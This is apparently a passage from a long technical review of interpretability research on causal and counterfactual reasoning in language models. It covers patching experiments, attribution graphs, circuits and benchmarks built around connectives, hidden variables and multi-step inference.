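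An intervention would have to act earlier in the model, and at positions other than the final token, to show whether it changes which event the model treats as the cause or only changes the answer. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) separates changes to the final token's state, which act on the output directly, from changes to the states of words in the prompt, whose effects must pass through the rest of the model. In the road example, one could replace the middle-layer states at the words for rain and the wet road with states from a story in which their causal roles are exchanged, and then ask both questions. If the patch changes which event the model treats as the cause, the answer to "Did the rain cause the wet road?" should change from yes to no, and the answer to "Did the wet road cause the rain?" from no to yes. If the patch only copies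 an answer, both questions should get the same answer.

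## Tracing how a stated cause shapes the predicted effect

A sentence can state a cause and leave the reader to predict the effect. After "It rained all night, so the driver was", most people expect to read that the driver had trouble. If "yet" replaces "so", they expect the driver to have managed anyway. Words like these, called discourse connectives, signal how one part of a text relates to another. They suit patching experiments because changing one word can reverse the correct continuation.

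But a model can find that continuation in two ways. It may work out what the rain did to the road, or it may register that rain is negative, that "so" keeps the mood of a sentence and that "yet" reverses it. In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) located the layers where two models use the connective and the clause before it, but the sentences they used can't show which explanation is right.

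### Sentences with one missing word

Bhattacharyya and Wein asked models to fill a gap with "able" or "unable". "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam" takes "able", and replacing "so" with "yet" changes the answer to "unable". If every sentence looked like this, a model could answer from the connective alone, so they added first clauses with negative verbs, such as "She breaks rules", and versions with "not".

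| First clause | With "so" | With "yet" |
|---|---|---|
| He studied hard | able | unable |
| He did not study hard | unable | able |
| She breaks rules | unable | able |
| She did not break rules | able | unable |

The answer is the product of three signs, $v \times n \times m$, where +1 means "able". The sign $v$ is +1 for a positive verb and −1 for a negative one, $n$ is −1 if the clause contains "not" and +1 otherwise, and $m$ is +1 for "so" and −1 for "yet". If all the types are equally common, no single word predicts the answer.

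The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each with 32 layers. Without worked examples in the prompt, they reached F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.80 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). The main experiments used prompts with four worked examples and covered only sentences the model had answered correctly.

The worked examples make the results harder to interpret, since a model can answer a new sentence of the same type by copying their pattern. Because all four examples in the prompt that Bhattacharyya and Wein print have positive verbs and no negation, "so" always goes with "able" and "yet" with "unable". Llama's precision and recall were perfect when the examples and the new sentence either all contained "not" or all lacked it, which suggests that it does some copying.

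### Measuring how far a patch moves the answer

For each patch, Bhattacharyya and Wein ran the model on a base sentence and on a source sentence with the opposite answer, then copied part of the source run into the base run. They measured the effect with the normalised logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities, and LD is the logit of "able" minus the logit of "unable":

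$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{base}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{source}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{base}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it moved the answer all the way to the source run's. The logits in this example are invented:

| Run | "able" | "unable" | LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "studied hard, so" | 14.0 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
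| Source: "studied hard, yet" | 10.5 | 12.5 | −2.0 |
| Base with the patch | 12.0 | 12.5 | −0.5 |

The NLD is (−0.5 − 3.0) / (−2.0 − 3.0) = 0.7. The patch has moved the logit difference 70% of the way from 3.0 to −2.0, and the model now answers "unable". With these logits, the answer changes once the NLD passes 0.6, so a patch with an NLD of 0.55 would have a large effect without changing the answer.

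### Where the connective takes effect

Bhattacharyya and Wein replaced the output of a layer's attention, its MLP, or the whole layer at two positions, the connective and the last token of the prompt. Patching the MLP had little effect. Patching attention changed the answer in early to middle layers at the connective, and in somewhat later layers at the last token. Patching the whole layer's output at the last token had almost no effect in the lower layers, but flipped the answer at around layer 15. They conclude that early and middle layers interpret the connective, middle layers combine it with the rest of the sentence, and later layers pass the decision on.

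Some of this follows from how patching works. In the first layers, the hidden state at "so" contains little besides the word itself. Overwriting it with the state for "yet" is nearly the same as editing the sentence, so a flipped prediction there confirms only that the connective affects the output. The layer where the patch stops working is more informative, because by then the information that affects the prediction has already been copied to later positions.

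At the last token, by contrast, late whole-layer patches carried over the source run's answer if they replaced the full residual stream, as Ding and Zhang's patch at layer 27 may have done. Layer 15 is therefore roughly where the information that decides the answer has reached the last token. Attention patches above layer 15 fail because each replaces only what one layer adds, and the residual stream already contains that information.

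Bhattacharyya and Wein also patched between sentences with the same connective, one with "not" in the first clause and one without, and report a similar pattern. Because the connective is the same in both runs, a patch at its position can flip the answer only if the state there contains information about the first clause and the model uses it.

Some layers also favour one answer regardless of the sentence. The attention outputs of layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tend to favour "unable", and those of layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 mostly favour "able". Because this bias stays the same whichever answer is correct, it can't distinguish a cause from a contrast.

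### Probes for sentiment

Bhattacharyya and Wein next trained linear probes to predict the sentiment of the verb, the sentiment of the whole first clause (which takes "not" into account), and the answer. They trained the probes on the output of every attention head, one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. At the connective, probes on heads in roughly layers 5 to 15 predicted both kinds of sentiment well. Probes on two heads in layer 3 predicted the answer almost perfectly. At the last token, probes on most heads after layer 11 predicted the answer accurately.

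A probe can find "able" as early as the connective "so" because the first clause and the connective already determine the answer. It cannot be reading a prediction about the exam, because the model processes text from left to right and has not yet reached "to pass the exam". In the printed examples, every ending is something a person would want, such as passing an exam, joining a team or arriving on time, so a model can fill the gap without information about the specific effect.

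The probe's training data determines whether its accuracy is evidence that those heads had combined the clause with the connective. A linear probe can't compute a product of signs from separate directions for the clause and the connective. Near-perfect accuracy would therefore mean that the model had already combined the two signs if the training sentences mixed positive and negative clauses evenly, but if all the clauses were positive, the probe only had to detect the connective. The published description of the data fits either case, and layer 3 is early enough that it's hard to rule out that the probe detected only the connective.

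In a conference poster on the same work, Bhattacharyya and Wein call verb and clause sentiment "important intermediate concepts". The probes show that sentiment can be decoded, but no experiment changed sentiment alone inside the model, so whether the model uses it remains untested.

### Estimating thousands of patches at once

Path patching tests individual connections, called edges. Each exact patch takes its own run of the model, and *AtP* (2024) points out that the largest models may have billions of places to patch. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a cheaper estimate. If $a$ is the activation in the base run, $\delta$ is the change that the patch would make, and $M$ is the score of interest (here LD), the true effect and its estimate are

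$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the slope of the score at the base run. The method multiplies this slope by the change in $a$, which treats the score as linear. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effects of all components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the same approximation to edges.

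Attribution patching's straight-line estimate can be wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that LD changes from base to source as $3 - t - 2.5t^2$, where $t$ runs from 0 (no patch) to 1 (full patch). The full patch lowers LD by 3.5, to −0.5, and flips the answer. The slope at the start is −1, so attribution patching predicts a drop of only 1 and no flip. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that most of this error comes from how later parts of the network respond, and much less from the component itself. They flag doubtful estimates by comparing the curved part of the change with the straight part. The ratio in this example is 2.5, and a ratio near 1 already means the error may be as large as the estimate.

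Bhattacharyya and Wein used a variant that averages the slope over several points between the two runs, and kept the 1,000 highest-scoring edges. For positive verbs, 51% of these edges were the same with and without worked examples, compared with 33.9% for negative verbs. When the prompt style was the same, positive and negative verbs shared 60.8% of edges without examples and 79.4% with two examples per class. They take this as a sign of a stable core of connections.

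That core may have nothing to do with causes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used the same kind of estimate to find the important attention heads and MLPs for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions, in five models. Removing the components found for a task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those found for other tasks. They studied whole components, not edges, but their result shows why an overlap needs a comparison with an unrelated task, which Bhattacharyya and Wein don't report.

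### A circuit for each relation

Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, did make such a comparison, and covered many more relations. A circuit is a small set of model components, and the connections between them, responsible for a behaviour. Their task gives the model an opening, a connective and two possible endings. After "Bob is hungry, so", the correct ending is "he goes to the canteen", and after "Bob is hungry, but", it is "the canteen is closed". The openings come from texts in which linguists have labelled the relations between clauses. GPT-4o-mini wrote the alternative endings for the 27,754 items.

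The researchers studied GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model from 2019. After training on the answer format alone, the model chose correctly in 46% of the original items and 58% of the altered ones. The researchers then fine-tuned it on separate items from the task, which raised both figures to 80%. The circuits therefore reflect a skill that the model learned largely from this fine-tuning.

Miao and Kan ranked the edges for each of 13 relations by attribution patching, then patched the top ones from the original run into the altered run. They measured faithfulness, the resulting logit difference between the two endings as a share of the full model's. About 200 edges, or 0.2% of the total, reached around 90% faithfulness. Randomly chosen edges had almost no effect until more than 1,000 were patched. A circuit for a different task, working out which of two people receives an object, levelled off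 at about 50%.

The circuits for any two relations shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 edges, whereas two random sets of that size would share fewer than one on average. The circuit for the unrelated task shared only about 20 edges with them. The two causal relations, reason ("because") and result ("so"), shared 564 of their top 1,000 edges, about as many as the two relations of contrast, which shared 568. All thirteen relations shared 137. Much of the overlap may come from the common task format, in which the model reads two options and picks one.

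The two causal relations were also among the harder ones for the model. Their circuits had lower faithfulness scores, and the edges common to both worked at least as well as the circuit found for each relation separately, which Miao and Kan attribute to the model's difficulty with these relations. Overlap between circuits also did not predict whether a circuit for one relation would work for another (correlation −0.007).

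Miao and Kan instructed GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the endings, to use negation or another sign of contrast after connectives such as "but", and specific causes or results after connectives such as "so". One ending after "but" reads "most other employees were not granted any wage increase". Fine-tuning could therefore teach a model to match "but" with an ending that contains "not", without teaching it which results follow from which causes. Making negation equally common in both endings would remove this cue.

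### Connectives with invented words

If models rely partly on familiar events and phrases, invented ones should make the task harder. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tests 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 8,880 questions about things with invented names. A reader can infer from "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" that wugs are leafy vegetables, and would infer that they are not if "hate" replaced "love". Replacing "Because" with "Although" reverses both conclusions, so the answer is again a product of signs.

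With causal connectives, 13 of the 17 models scored at least 55%, where chance is 50%. Only a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 exceeded 75% on both kinds of causal connective. With concessive connectives such as "although" and "even though", every model scored at chance. Larger models did no better overall, and neither did models trained on more examples of a connective, judging by its frequency in a large collection of web text.

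When Brubaker and colleagues used sentences about real things ("Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale"), accuracy rose, particularly in larger models. It improved least for concessive connectives. A model that has encoded that mangos are fruits can answer without using the connective.

This is some evidence against the idea that models apply one general rule to any pairing of sentiment and connective. Llama-3.1-8B was at chance on concessive connectives here, while the similar Llama-3-8B did very well on sentences with "yet". Those sentences used familiar material, such as studying and exams, which may have helped because the model had learned either the effects involved or common phrases. The tasks differ in other ways too. Brubaker and colleagues' questions require a step from what a person prefers to what a wug is, and they ask for a yes or no. In that format, other Qwen2.5 models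 answered no to causal directions that they could correctly choose from two options. Brubaker and colleagues also didn't look inside the models.

### An effect, or a connective combined with sentiment

The so/yet sentences would give the same answers, patching results and probe scores under either explanation, because in every type of sentence in the table the expected effect is good exactly when the clause stating the cause is positive. A model that represents effects would infer from "studied hard" that John should pass, then keep or reverse that expectation depending on the connective. A model that tracks mood would label the clause as positive, then keep or reverse that label in the same way.

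An earlier study, *Causal Interventions on Causal Paths* (Lee, Lum and colleagues, 2024), changed the content and kept the connective. It tested GPT-2 small on sentences with "because" and "so", then swapped one word to make the causal link implausible, as in "we went shopping because we were sleepy" instead of "bored". Attention between the cause and effect clauses was strongest in the first two or three of the model's 12 layers. Patching identified a few heads from the middle layers onwards that responded to the swap. Keeping the connective fixed avoids the earlier problem, but "bored" may also appear near "shopping" more often than "sleepy" does, so the heads could be responding to familiar combinations of words.

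In the road example, an experiment can separate the effect from the mood by choosing first clauses in which the two disagree. Every prompt begins by saying that the car has worn tyres. It continues with one of these clauses and ends with "so the car was ___ to stop at the junction":

| | Wet road: "unable" | Dry road: "able" |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant clause | Volunteers washed the street | The sun shone all day |
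| Unpleasant clause | A storm hit the town | A drought gripped the town |

The mood rule gives the wrong answer for both the volunteers and the drought. None of the clauses specifies whether the road is wet or dry, so the model has to infer it. Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did this with an unstated diagnosis.

Correct answers would still not show that the model represents wetness, so the next step is to patch its internal state. The best place to do this is the end of the first clause, before the model has processed the connective or anything about the car. If the state there represents how wet the road is, copying it from the volunteers' run into the storm run should not change the answer, but copying it from the drought run should change "unable" to "able". If it represents mood, copying it from the volunteers' run should change the answer, and copying it from the drought run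 should not.

A different ending can then test whether the patch changes the model's representation of the road or only its preference for an answer word. Snails cross wet pavement more easily than dry pavement, so the correct ending after the storm clause is "so the snails were able to cross". If the drought patch changes the represented wetness, it should move the answer towards "able" for the car and towards "unable" for the snails. A stored preference for one word would move both answers the same way. With "yet" instead of "so", each shift should reverse. The experiment should also include prompts with no connective ("Volunteers washed the street. Was the car able to stop?"), since the road's wetness doesn't depend on the word "so".

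If these patches have no effect, the model might still represent the wet street. It may infer that the street is wet only after processing the words about the car, or spread the information over several words of the first clause. The researcher would then have to patch later positions and the whole clause before concluding that the model relies on mood.

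## Finding what the model holds when it reasons about what did not happen

The experiments so far concern causes and effects that a text presents as real. A counterfactual question adds an imagined case, such as whether a car that skidded in the rain would have skidded without the rain. To reach the answer of 0.2, a reasoner infers the worn tyres from the skid (abduction), removes the rain (action) and works out what follows (prediction).

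A model that reasons this way has to represent the altered premise (no rain), the retained facts (this car has worn tyres) and the altered outcome (a skid only if somebody washed the street). The retained facts make the question counterfactual. If the prompt states that the tyres are worn, a model can remove the rain and compute 0.2 without using the skid, so the question tests only intervention even though it is worded as a counterfactual. If deleting the report of what happened leaves the correct answer unchanged, the question doesn't require abduction.

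Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, argue that many published tests skip abduction in this way. One example is a test that asked GPT-4 to add numbers in base nine, where 27 plus 62 is 100. The premise is unusual, but GPT-4 had no hidden fact to infer.

### Hiding a number in a program

To force abduction, Vashishtha and colleagues wrote short Python functions with an input $x$ that the model can see and a number $r$ that it can't. In one of the simplest, $r$ is a whole number from 2 to 8:

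```
if x > 15:
    if r < 5:
        result = x + r
    else:
        result = r * x
else:
    result = r - x
```

Suppose the function returned 22 when $x$ was 18. What would it have returned if $x$ had been 10? Only $r = 4$ gives 22 when $x$ is 18, so the answer is 4 − 10 = −6. In the interventional version, $r$ is given as 4, so the first run is irrelevant.

They built word problems with the same structure. Ravi orders 6 catering trays at 68 dollars each, with a 14% discount on the food and an unstated service fee per tray, and the total is 353.88 dollars. What would 11 trays have cost? The total implies a fee of 50 cents per tray, so the answer is 648.78 dollars. A solver who ignored the fee would answer 643.28 dollars, just as someone who ignored the skid would answer 0.06 instead of 0.2.

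Vashishtha and colleagues write that reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and o4-mini are nearly perfect on the interventional programs but score less than half on the counterfactual ones. Their own results support "less than half" for only one of the four sets of programs, the one with three hidden numbers. These are the percentages of counterfactual programs that four of the models answered exactly right:

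| Model | Simple if/else | Long if/else | While loops | Three hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 74.4 | 42.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 54.9 | 73.0 | 58.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 60.6 | 59.0 | 46.9 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 4.4 | 41.7 |

Abduction probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Many of the functions return only the remainder after a division, so several hidden values can fit one output. The model then has to list every answer that could follow, whereas the interventional version has a single answer. When partly correct lists get credit, o4-mini's score on the simple programs rises from 76.2 to 91.1. In the set with three hidden numbers, the example prompt gives no range for them, so a model may also propose values that fit the first run but are missing from the answer key.

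The word problems are a cleaner test because the hidden fee in a case like Ravi's has only one possible value. All eight models tested on them still did worse when they had to infer the hidden amount. The drop ranged from 6.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-72B to 24.5 for GPT-4o, which fell from 93.1% to 68.6%.

Vashishtha and colleagues also had o4-mini grade the models' written reasoning. Larger Qwen2.5 models computed more accurately, but they were not consistently better at inferring the hidden number $r$ and then using it. However, the grading rules penalise a model that starts by trying every possible value of $r$, even though keeping the values that reproduce the observed output is a slow but valid form of abduction.

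A bigger limitation for studying the models' internals is that the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so a model can write down "$r$ is 4" and read it back later. Its score doesn't show whether its hidden states contained the inferred number before it wrote that line.

Vashishtha and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on the simple if/else programs, rewarding it for correct final answers. Its exact score rose from 13.9 to 67.8 on such programs, and from 17.9 to 36.3 on programs with three hidden numbers, which were not part of this training. Comparing the model's hidden states before and after training would be one way to search for an inferred value of $r$.

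All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) presents a newer test, WhatIfBench, which uses a language model to turn each free-form answer into a graph of causal claims. Its results therefore aren't comparable with exact-match scores on programs.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) suggests that language models struggle with counterfactual questions because their training data mostly records what happened. A model therefore learns $P(Y \mid T=0, Z)$, where $Y$ is the answer, $T=0$ marks the factual form of a question and $Z$ is the rest of it. The data rarely includes the outcome for $T=1$, the counterfactual form. This can't fully explain the results on programs, where the models lacked the value of $r$, because the interventional versions also change the input and the reasoning models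 handled those well.

### Carrying noise from one observation to another

A small model trained on a single task makes it easier to say exactly what it has to infer. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained transformers of the GPT-2 type from scratch on sequences of numbers instead of text. Within each sequence, the numbers follow

$$y = \beta x + u$$

where the coefficient $\beta$ stays the same and every observation has its own noise $u$. The model sees up to 50 pairs of $x$ and $y$, then a pointer to one of them and a new value $x'$. It has to predict what $y$ would have been in that observation if $x$ had been $x'$ and the noise had stayed the same.

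Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and the pointer selects the observation $x=3$, $y=7$. The noise is $7 - 2 \times 3 = 1$. With $x'=5$, the answer is $2 \times 5 + 1 = 11$. The noise corresponds to the worn tyres, since the model has to infer it from what happened and use it in the imagined case.

The standard model, with 12 layers, learned to predict these answers, and its error fell as it saw more examples. But it could do so without ever computing $u$. Substituting $u = y - \beta x$ gives

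$$y' = y + \beta\,(x' - x)$$

which is 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 in the example. Miller and colleagues prove a general version. Whenever $x$ and $y$ together determine the noise, one can write the counterfactual answer as a function of the observed values and $x'$, with no separate term for the noise. They use this to explain why a transformer can solve the task by copying and transforming earlier values. It also means that accurate answers are not evidence of an internal value for $u$, just as a correct prediction of the skid is not evidence of a value for the wet road.

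An even simpler shortcut is to find $\beta$ and the sequence's average noise, and use that average in place of $u$. In this training data, the noise values within a sequence vary around their common average with a variance of 1, while the correct answers have a variance of 169. A model using this shortcut would have a mean squared error of about 1, so it would look very accurate while skipping abduction. Miller and colleagues describe the standard model's error as near optimal. After many examples the optimum is well below 1, so an error that low would be evidence that the model uses the noise of the particular observation.

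Their results for three other functions don't pass this test. They compare the errors with the variance of the correct answers, which is at least ten times larger, but the shortcut would do about as well as the models:

| Function | Full transformer | Attention-only transformer | Average noise used in place of $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 0.0058 | 0.0186 | at most 0.0059 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0005 | 0.0016 | at most 0.0004 |
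| Multiplicative noise | 0.0437 | 0.0671 | about 0.046 |

The last column is calculated from the published settings, for a predictor that knows $\beta$ and the average noise exactly. A real model has to estimate both and would do somewhat worse, so these transformers may be doing some abduction. With multiplicative noise, however, the full transformer's error was only slightly below the shortcut's, and the attention-only model's was higher, even though the exact answer is just $y \cdot x'/x$.

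Miller and colleagues trained separate versions of a transformer to find out which parts matter, rather than removing parts from a trained model. Versions with only attention learned the task, while a version with only MLPs did no better than always guessing the average answer. The MLP-only version was bound to fail, because without attention the final position receives no information from the earlier pairs.

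Among models with eight attention heads in total, those that spread the heads over four or eight layers did best. A model with all eight in one layer did not do significantly better with 50 examples than with one. This suggests that the computation needs several steps in sequence, but doesn't show what they are. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence without attention, also learned the task, so attention isn't essential to it. With long contexts, two of the three types of recurrent network did about as well as the transformer.

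Miller and colleagues describe attention patterns only for a second task, in which the model reads a simulated history of predators and prey, then has to continue an imagined history with a different starting point but the same random disturbances. In an eight-layer attention-only model, one head copies information forward by one position, and five later heads attend mostly to recent positions. The patterns they plot connect tokens within the imagined history, but the model has to get the disturbances from the first history. They did not train a probe for the disturbances or edit the hidden states of a trained model.

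A patching experiment on the first task could test whether the model computes the noise $u$. The recipient is the sequence above, with $\beta=2$ and the observation (3, 7), and the donor is a sequence with $\beta=5$ and the observation (2, 11). Both observations have a noise of 1. If the patched part of the hidden state holds the noise, the prediction for $x'=5$ should remain 11. If it holds the observation, the model will apply the recipient's coefficient to the donor's observation and predict 11 + 2 × (5 − 2) = 17.

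### A false statement that the model can copy

Earlier work on "counterfactuals" inside language models studied something simpler than reasoning about what did not happen. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can continue with "Apple", which it learned in training, or with "Google", which appears in the prompt. GPT-2 favoured the false answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

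Ortu and colleagues tracked the factual and false answers across layers with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate hidden state directly into scores for the next token. In GPT-2's early layers, the factual answer scored highest at the subject ("iPhone") and the false answer scored highest at the false word. In later layers, both scores rose at the last token, where the false answer scored higher from about the fifth layer onwards. Attention contributed more to this difference than the MLPs did.

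Two attention heads in the last two layers attended to the false answer, "Google", and lowered its score, but did little to promote "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by five, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. Removing both heads cut that share to under 1%. The model therefore uses these heads, but their influence is on whether it copies a word.

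Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results and found further signs of copying. When they turned the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 gave the factual answer in 49.8% of prompts, compared with about 5% in the original format. This rewording increased factual answers about as much as the edit to the attention heads did. Replacing "Redefine" with "Fact Check" made GPT-2 slightly more likely to repeat the false statement, so the model was hardly treating the first word as an instruction to imagine something.

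Dotsinski and colleagues also found a problem with the evidence that GPT-2 recalls the fact at the subject position. Over half of the prompts used were about cars or computers, and many of the product names, such as "Microsoft Office 2007", contain the answer. Editing individual heads also worked less well in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, where switching off the main head for the false answer or boosting the two main heads for the factual one raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%.

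Accepting a false premise is only the first part of a counterfactual inference. The prompt already contained the false answer, so the models never had to work out what would follow from it. In the road example, this would be like reading "It did not rain" and repeating it. A counterfactual reasoner would also have to infer that the road would be dry, assume the tyres were still worn, and predict what the car would do.

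### Impossible events and events that did not happen

A model might also represent how possible an imagined event is. *Shades of Zero* (2025) provides phrases for testing this, each with endings that make the event probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable. Baking a cake in an air fryer, for example, is improbable but physically possible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that the probabilities models assign to sentences don't reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones.

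*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) describes "modal difference vectors", directions in a model's hidden states that capture, for example, the difference between impossible and improbable events. These vectors identified an event's category better than the model's output probabilities did, and they also tracked how people sorted the events.

Such a direction would not be enough to mark a counterfactual, because whether an event is counterfactual depends on the rest of the story. A day without rain is possible, and it is counterfactual only if the story says that it rained. To look for a marker that depends on the story, a researcher could keep a sentence such as "The road is dry" fixed and vary whether the story presents it as real or imagined.

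### What a counterfactual feature would have to carry

A counterfactual reasoner has to represent the altered premise, the retained facts and the altered outcome. The evidence is best for the altered premise, but it is limited to a false word that GPT-2 copies or suppresses. None of these experiments isolates an altered outcome that the model had to infer. Ding and Zhang's subspace $V_{cs}$ doesn't either, because it tracks the direction of the answer, even though it comes from counterfactual pairs of prompts. For the retained facts, the model's behaviour on the linear task may depend on an inferred value, but nobody has yet located that value in the hidden states.

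The retained facts are a good target because a model has to infer them rather than copy them from the prompt. In the road example, three short accounts would be enough to test for them. Each gives the rules, the probabilities and the fact that nobody washed the street, but leaves out the condition of the tyres. Each ends with the same question: how likely would a skid have been if there had been no rain but somebody had washed the street?

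| What happened | What it implies about the tyres | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| It rained and the car skidded | Worn | 1 |
| It rained and the car did not skid | Not worn | 0 |
| It did not rain and the car did not skid | Nothing | 0.3 |

The last two accounts report the same outcome but have different answers, so a model can't get both right by repeating what the car did. If the model holds an inferred value for the tyres, patching it from the first account into the third should raise the answer from 0.3 to 1, and patching it from the second should lower the answer to 0. After either patch, the model should still answer that the car in the third account did not skid, because that road was dry. If the first patch had carried over only the information that a car skidded, the model would probably answer that this car skidded too.

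## Following an intermediate through the layers of one forward pass

A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, which produces the next token. Each layer runs only once per token, so an intermediate result, such as the inference from a skid that the tyres were worn, has to appear early enough for later layers to use it. The clearest evidence that this happens comes from two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Most of these questions only involve looking up facts, but one medical case involves reasoning about causes.

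### Drawing the path for a single prompt

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. Its main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another, and ultimately the model's predicted token, on a single prompt.

To build one, they trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Claude's MLPs using a few active features out of 30 million. For each prompt, they kept Claude's attention patterns fixed and added error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. This let them compute how much each feature contributes to each later one. Finally, they discarded minor contributions and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

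The graph describes this substitute network, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing features in Claude itself. Their method holds the earlier layers at their altered values, so the direct effects there automatically agree with the graph, and changes in Claude's answer are better evidence. The graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, so the cases show that a mechanism can occur but not how common it is.

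### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". A shortcut also links Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and Claude answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Claude answer with something other than a capital.

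They then replaced the intermediate concept, Texas, with California. They collected the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas run and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento". General damage to the computation could have stopped Claude from answering "Austin", but it was unlikely to make Claude name California's capital instead.

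However, the California features may partly encode the answer "Sacramento", in which case the swap would work even without a second step. Later experiments on other Claude models address this problem.

The Dallas case resembles a causal chain only in form. Dallas doesn't bring about Texas, and Texas doesn't bring about Austin.

### From symptoms to a disease to another symptom

The medical case is closer to causal reasoning. The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. Claude has to name the one other symptom to ask about. Its two most likely answers are visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure.

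The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but Claude activated features for it, including some that respond most strongly to the word itself. In the graph, the pregnancy features contribute most to the preeclampsia features, then the blood pressure features, while the other findings contribute less. The preeclampsia features promote features for further symptoms, including the two in Claude's likely answers. Claude also activated features for a competing explanation, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts.

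When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off. Claude's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease, the other diagnosis Claude had represented.

This task requires inferring a disease from its symptoms and then predicting another of its effects. The first step resembles abduction, but the question isn't counterfactual.

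The experiment shows that Claude used the preeclampsia features, but not that it represented the disease as a cause. Medical texts mention preeclampsia together with visual disturbances, so a feature that only encoded which things occur together would produce the same graph and the same change of answer. Pregnancy and high blood pressure both feed into the preeclampsia features, although the disease causes high blood pressure but not pregnancy. The features that Lindsey and colleagues suppressed included some that respond to discussions of preeclampsia's symptoms, so suppressing them may have removed some of the predicted effects directly, as well as the diagnosis.

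Two follow-up questions could test whether the model represents preeclampsia as a cause. If this woman had never developed preeclampsia, would her blood pressure be normal, and would she still be pregnant? A model that represents the disease as a cause should answer yes to both, while one that has only learned which things occur together may conclude that she would not be pregnant. Researchers could then suppress the preeclampsia features and check whether the model can no longer tell the two questions apart.

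Lindsey and colleagues also drew graphs for three similar prompts but report no interventions on them. In two of the graphs, an unstated diagnosis again led to the question Claude suggested. Bleeding around the brain led to a question about neck stiffness, and meningitis led to one about a rash. The third patient had symptoms of heart failure, and Claude sensibly suggested asking about chest pain, but the graph did not make clear whether Claude had compared the likely diagnoses.

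### When the intermediate arrives too late

To find out where each step happens, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, examined two open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on two-step questions built from Wikidata. One question asks for the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. They describe three stages:

1. In early layers, the model works out the country at the end of the phrase that describes it.
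2. In middle layers, it moves the country and the requested relation (here, "official currency") to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, it combines them to produce the answer.

They tested this account by patching at the last token. Replacing the representation of France with that of China should change the answer to "renminbi", while replacing "official currency" with "capital" should change it to "Paris". Swapping the country or other intermediate succeeded in 85.35% of cases in Llama-3-8B and 97.29% in Qwen2.5-7B. Swapping the relation succeeded in 56.20% and 55.40% of cases, respectively.

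These success rates don't rule out the possibility that the patch carries over a finished answer. If the state for China came from a question about China's currency, it could already contain "renminbi". A state from a question about China's capital would be a better test. If the patch transfers only the country, the model should still answer "renminbi", but if the patch transfers the finished answer, the model should answer "Beijing".

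Yao and colleagues also studied questions that the models got wrong despite being able to answer each step separately. They copied hidden states into another prompt that makes the model put the states' content into words, and recorded the first layer where the intermediate or the answer appeared. The table gives the share of Llama-3-8B's questions in which they detected each item, with the average layer where it first appeared, out of 32, in brackets.

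| Item and position | Correct answer | Wrong here, but right on a related question | Wrong on every related question |
|---|---|---|---|
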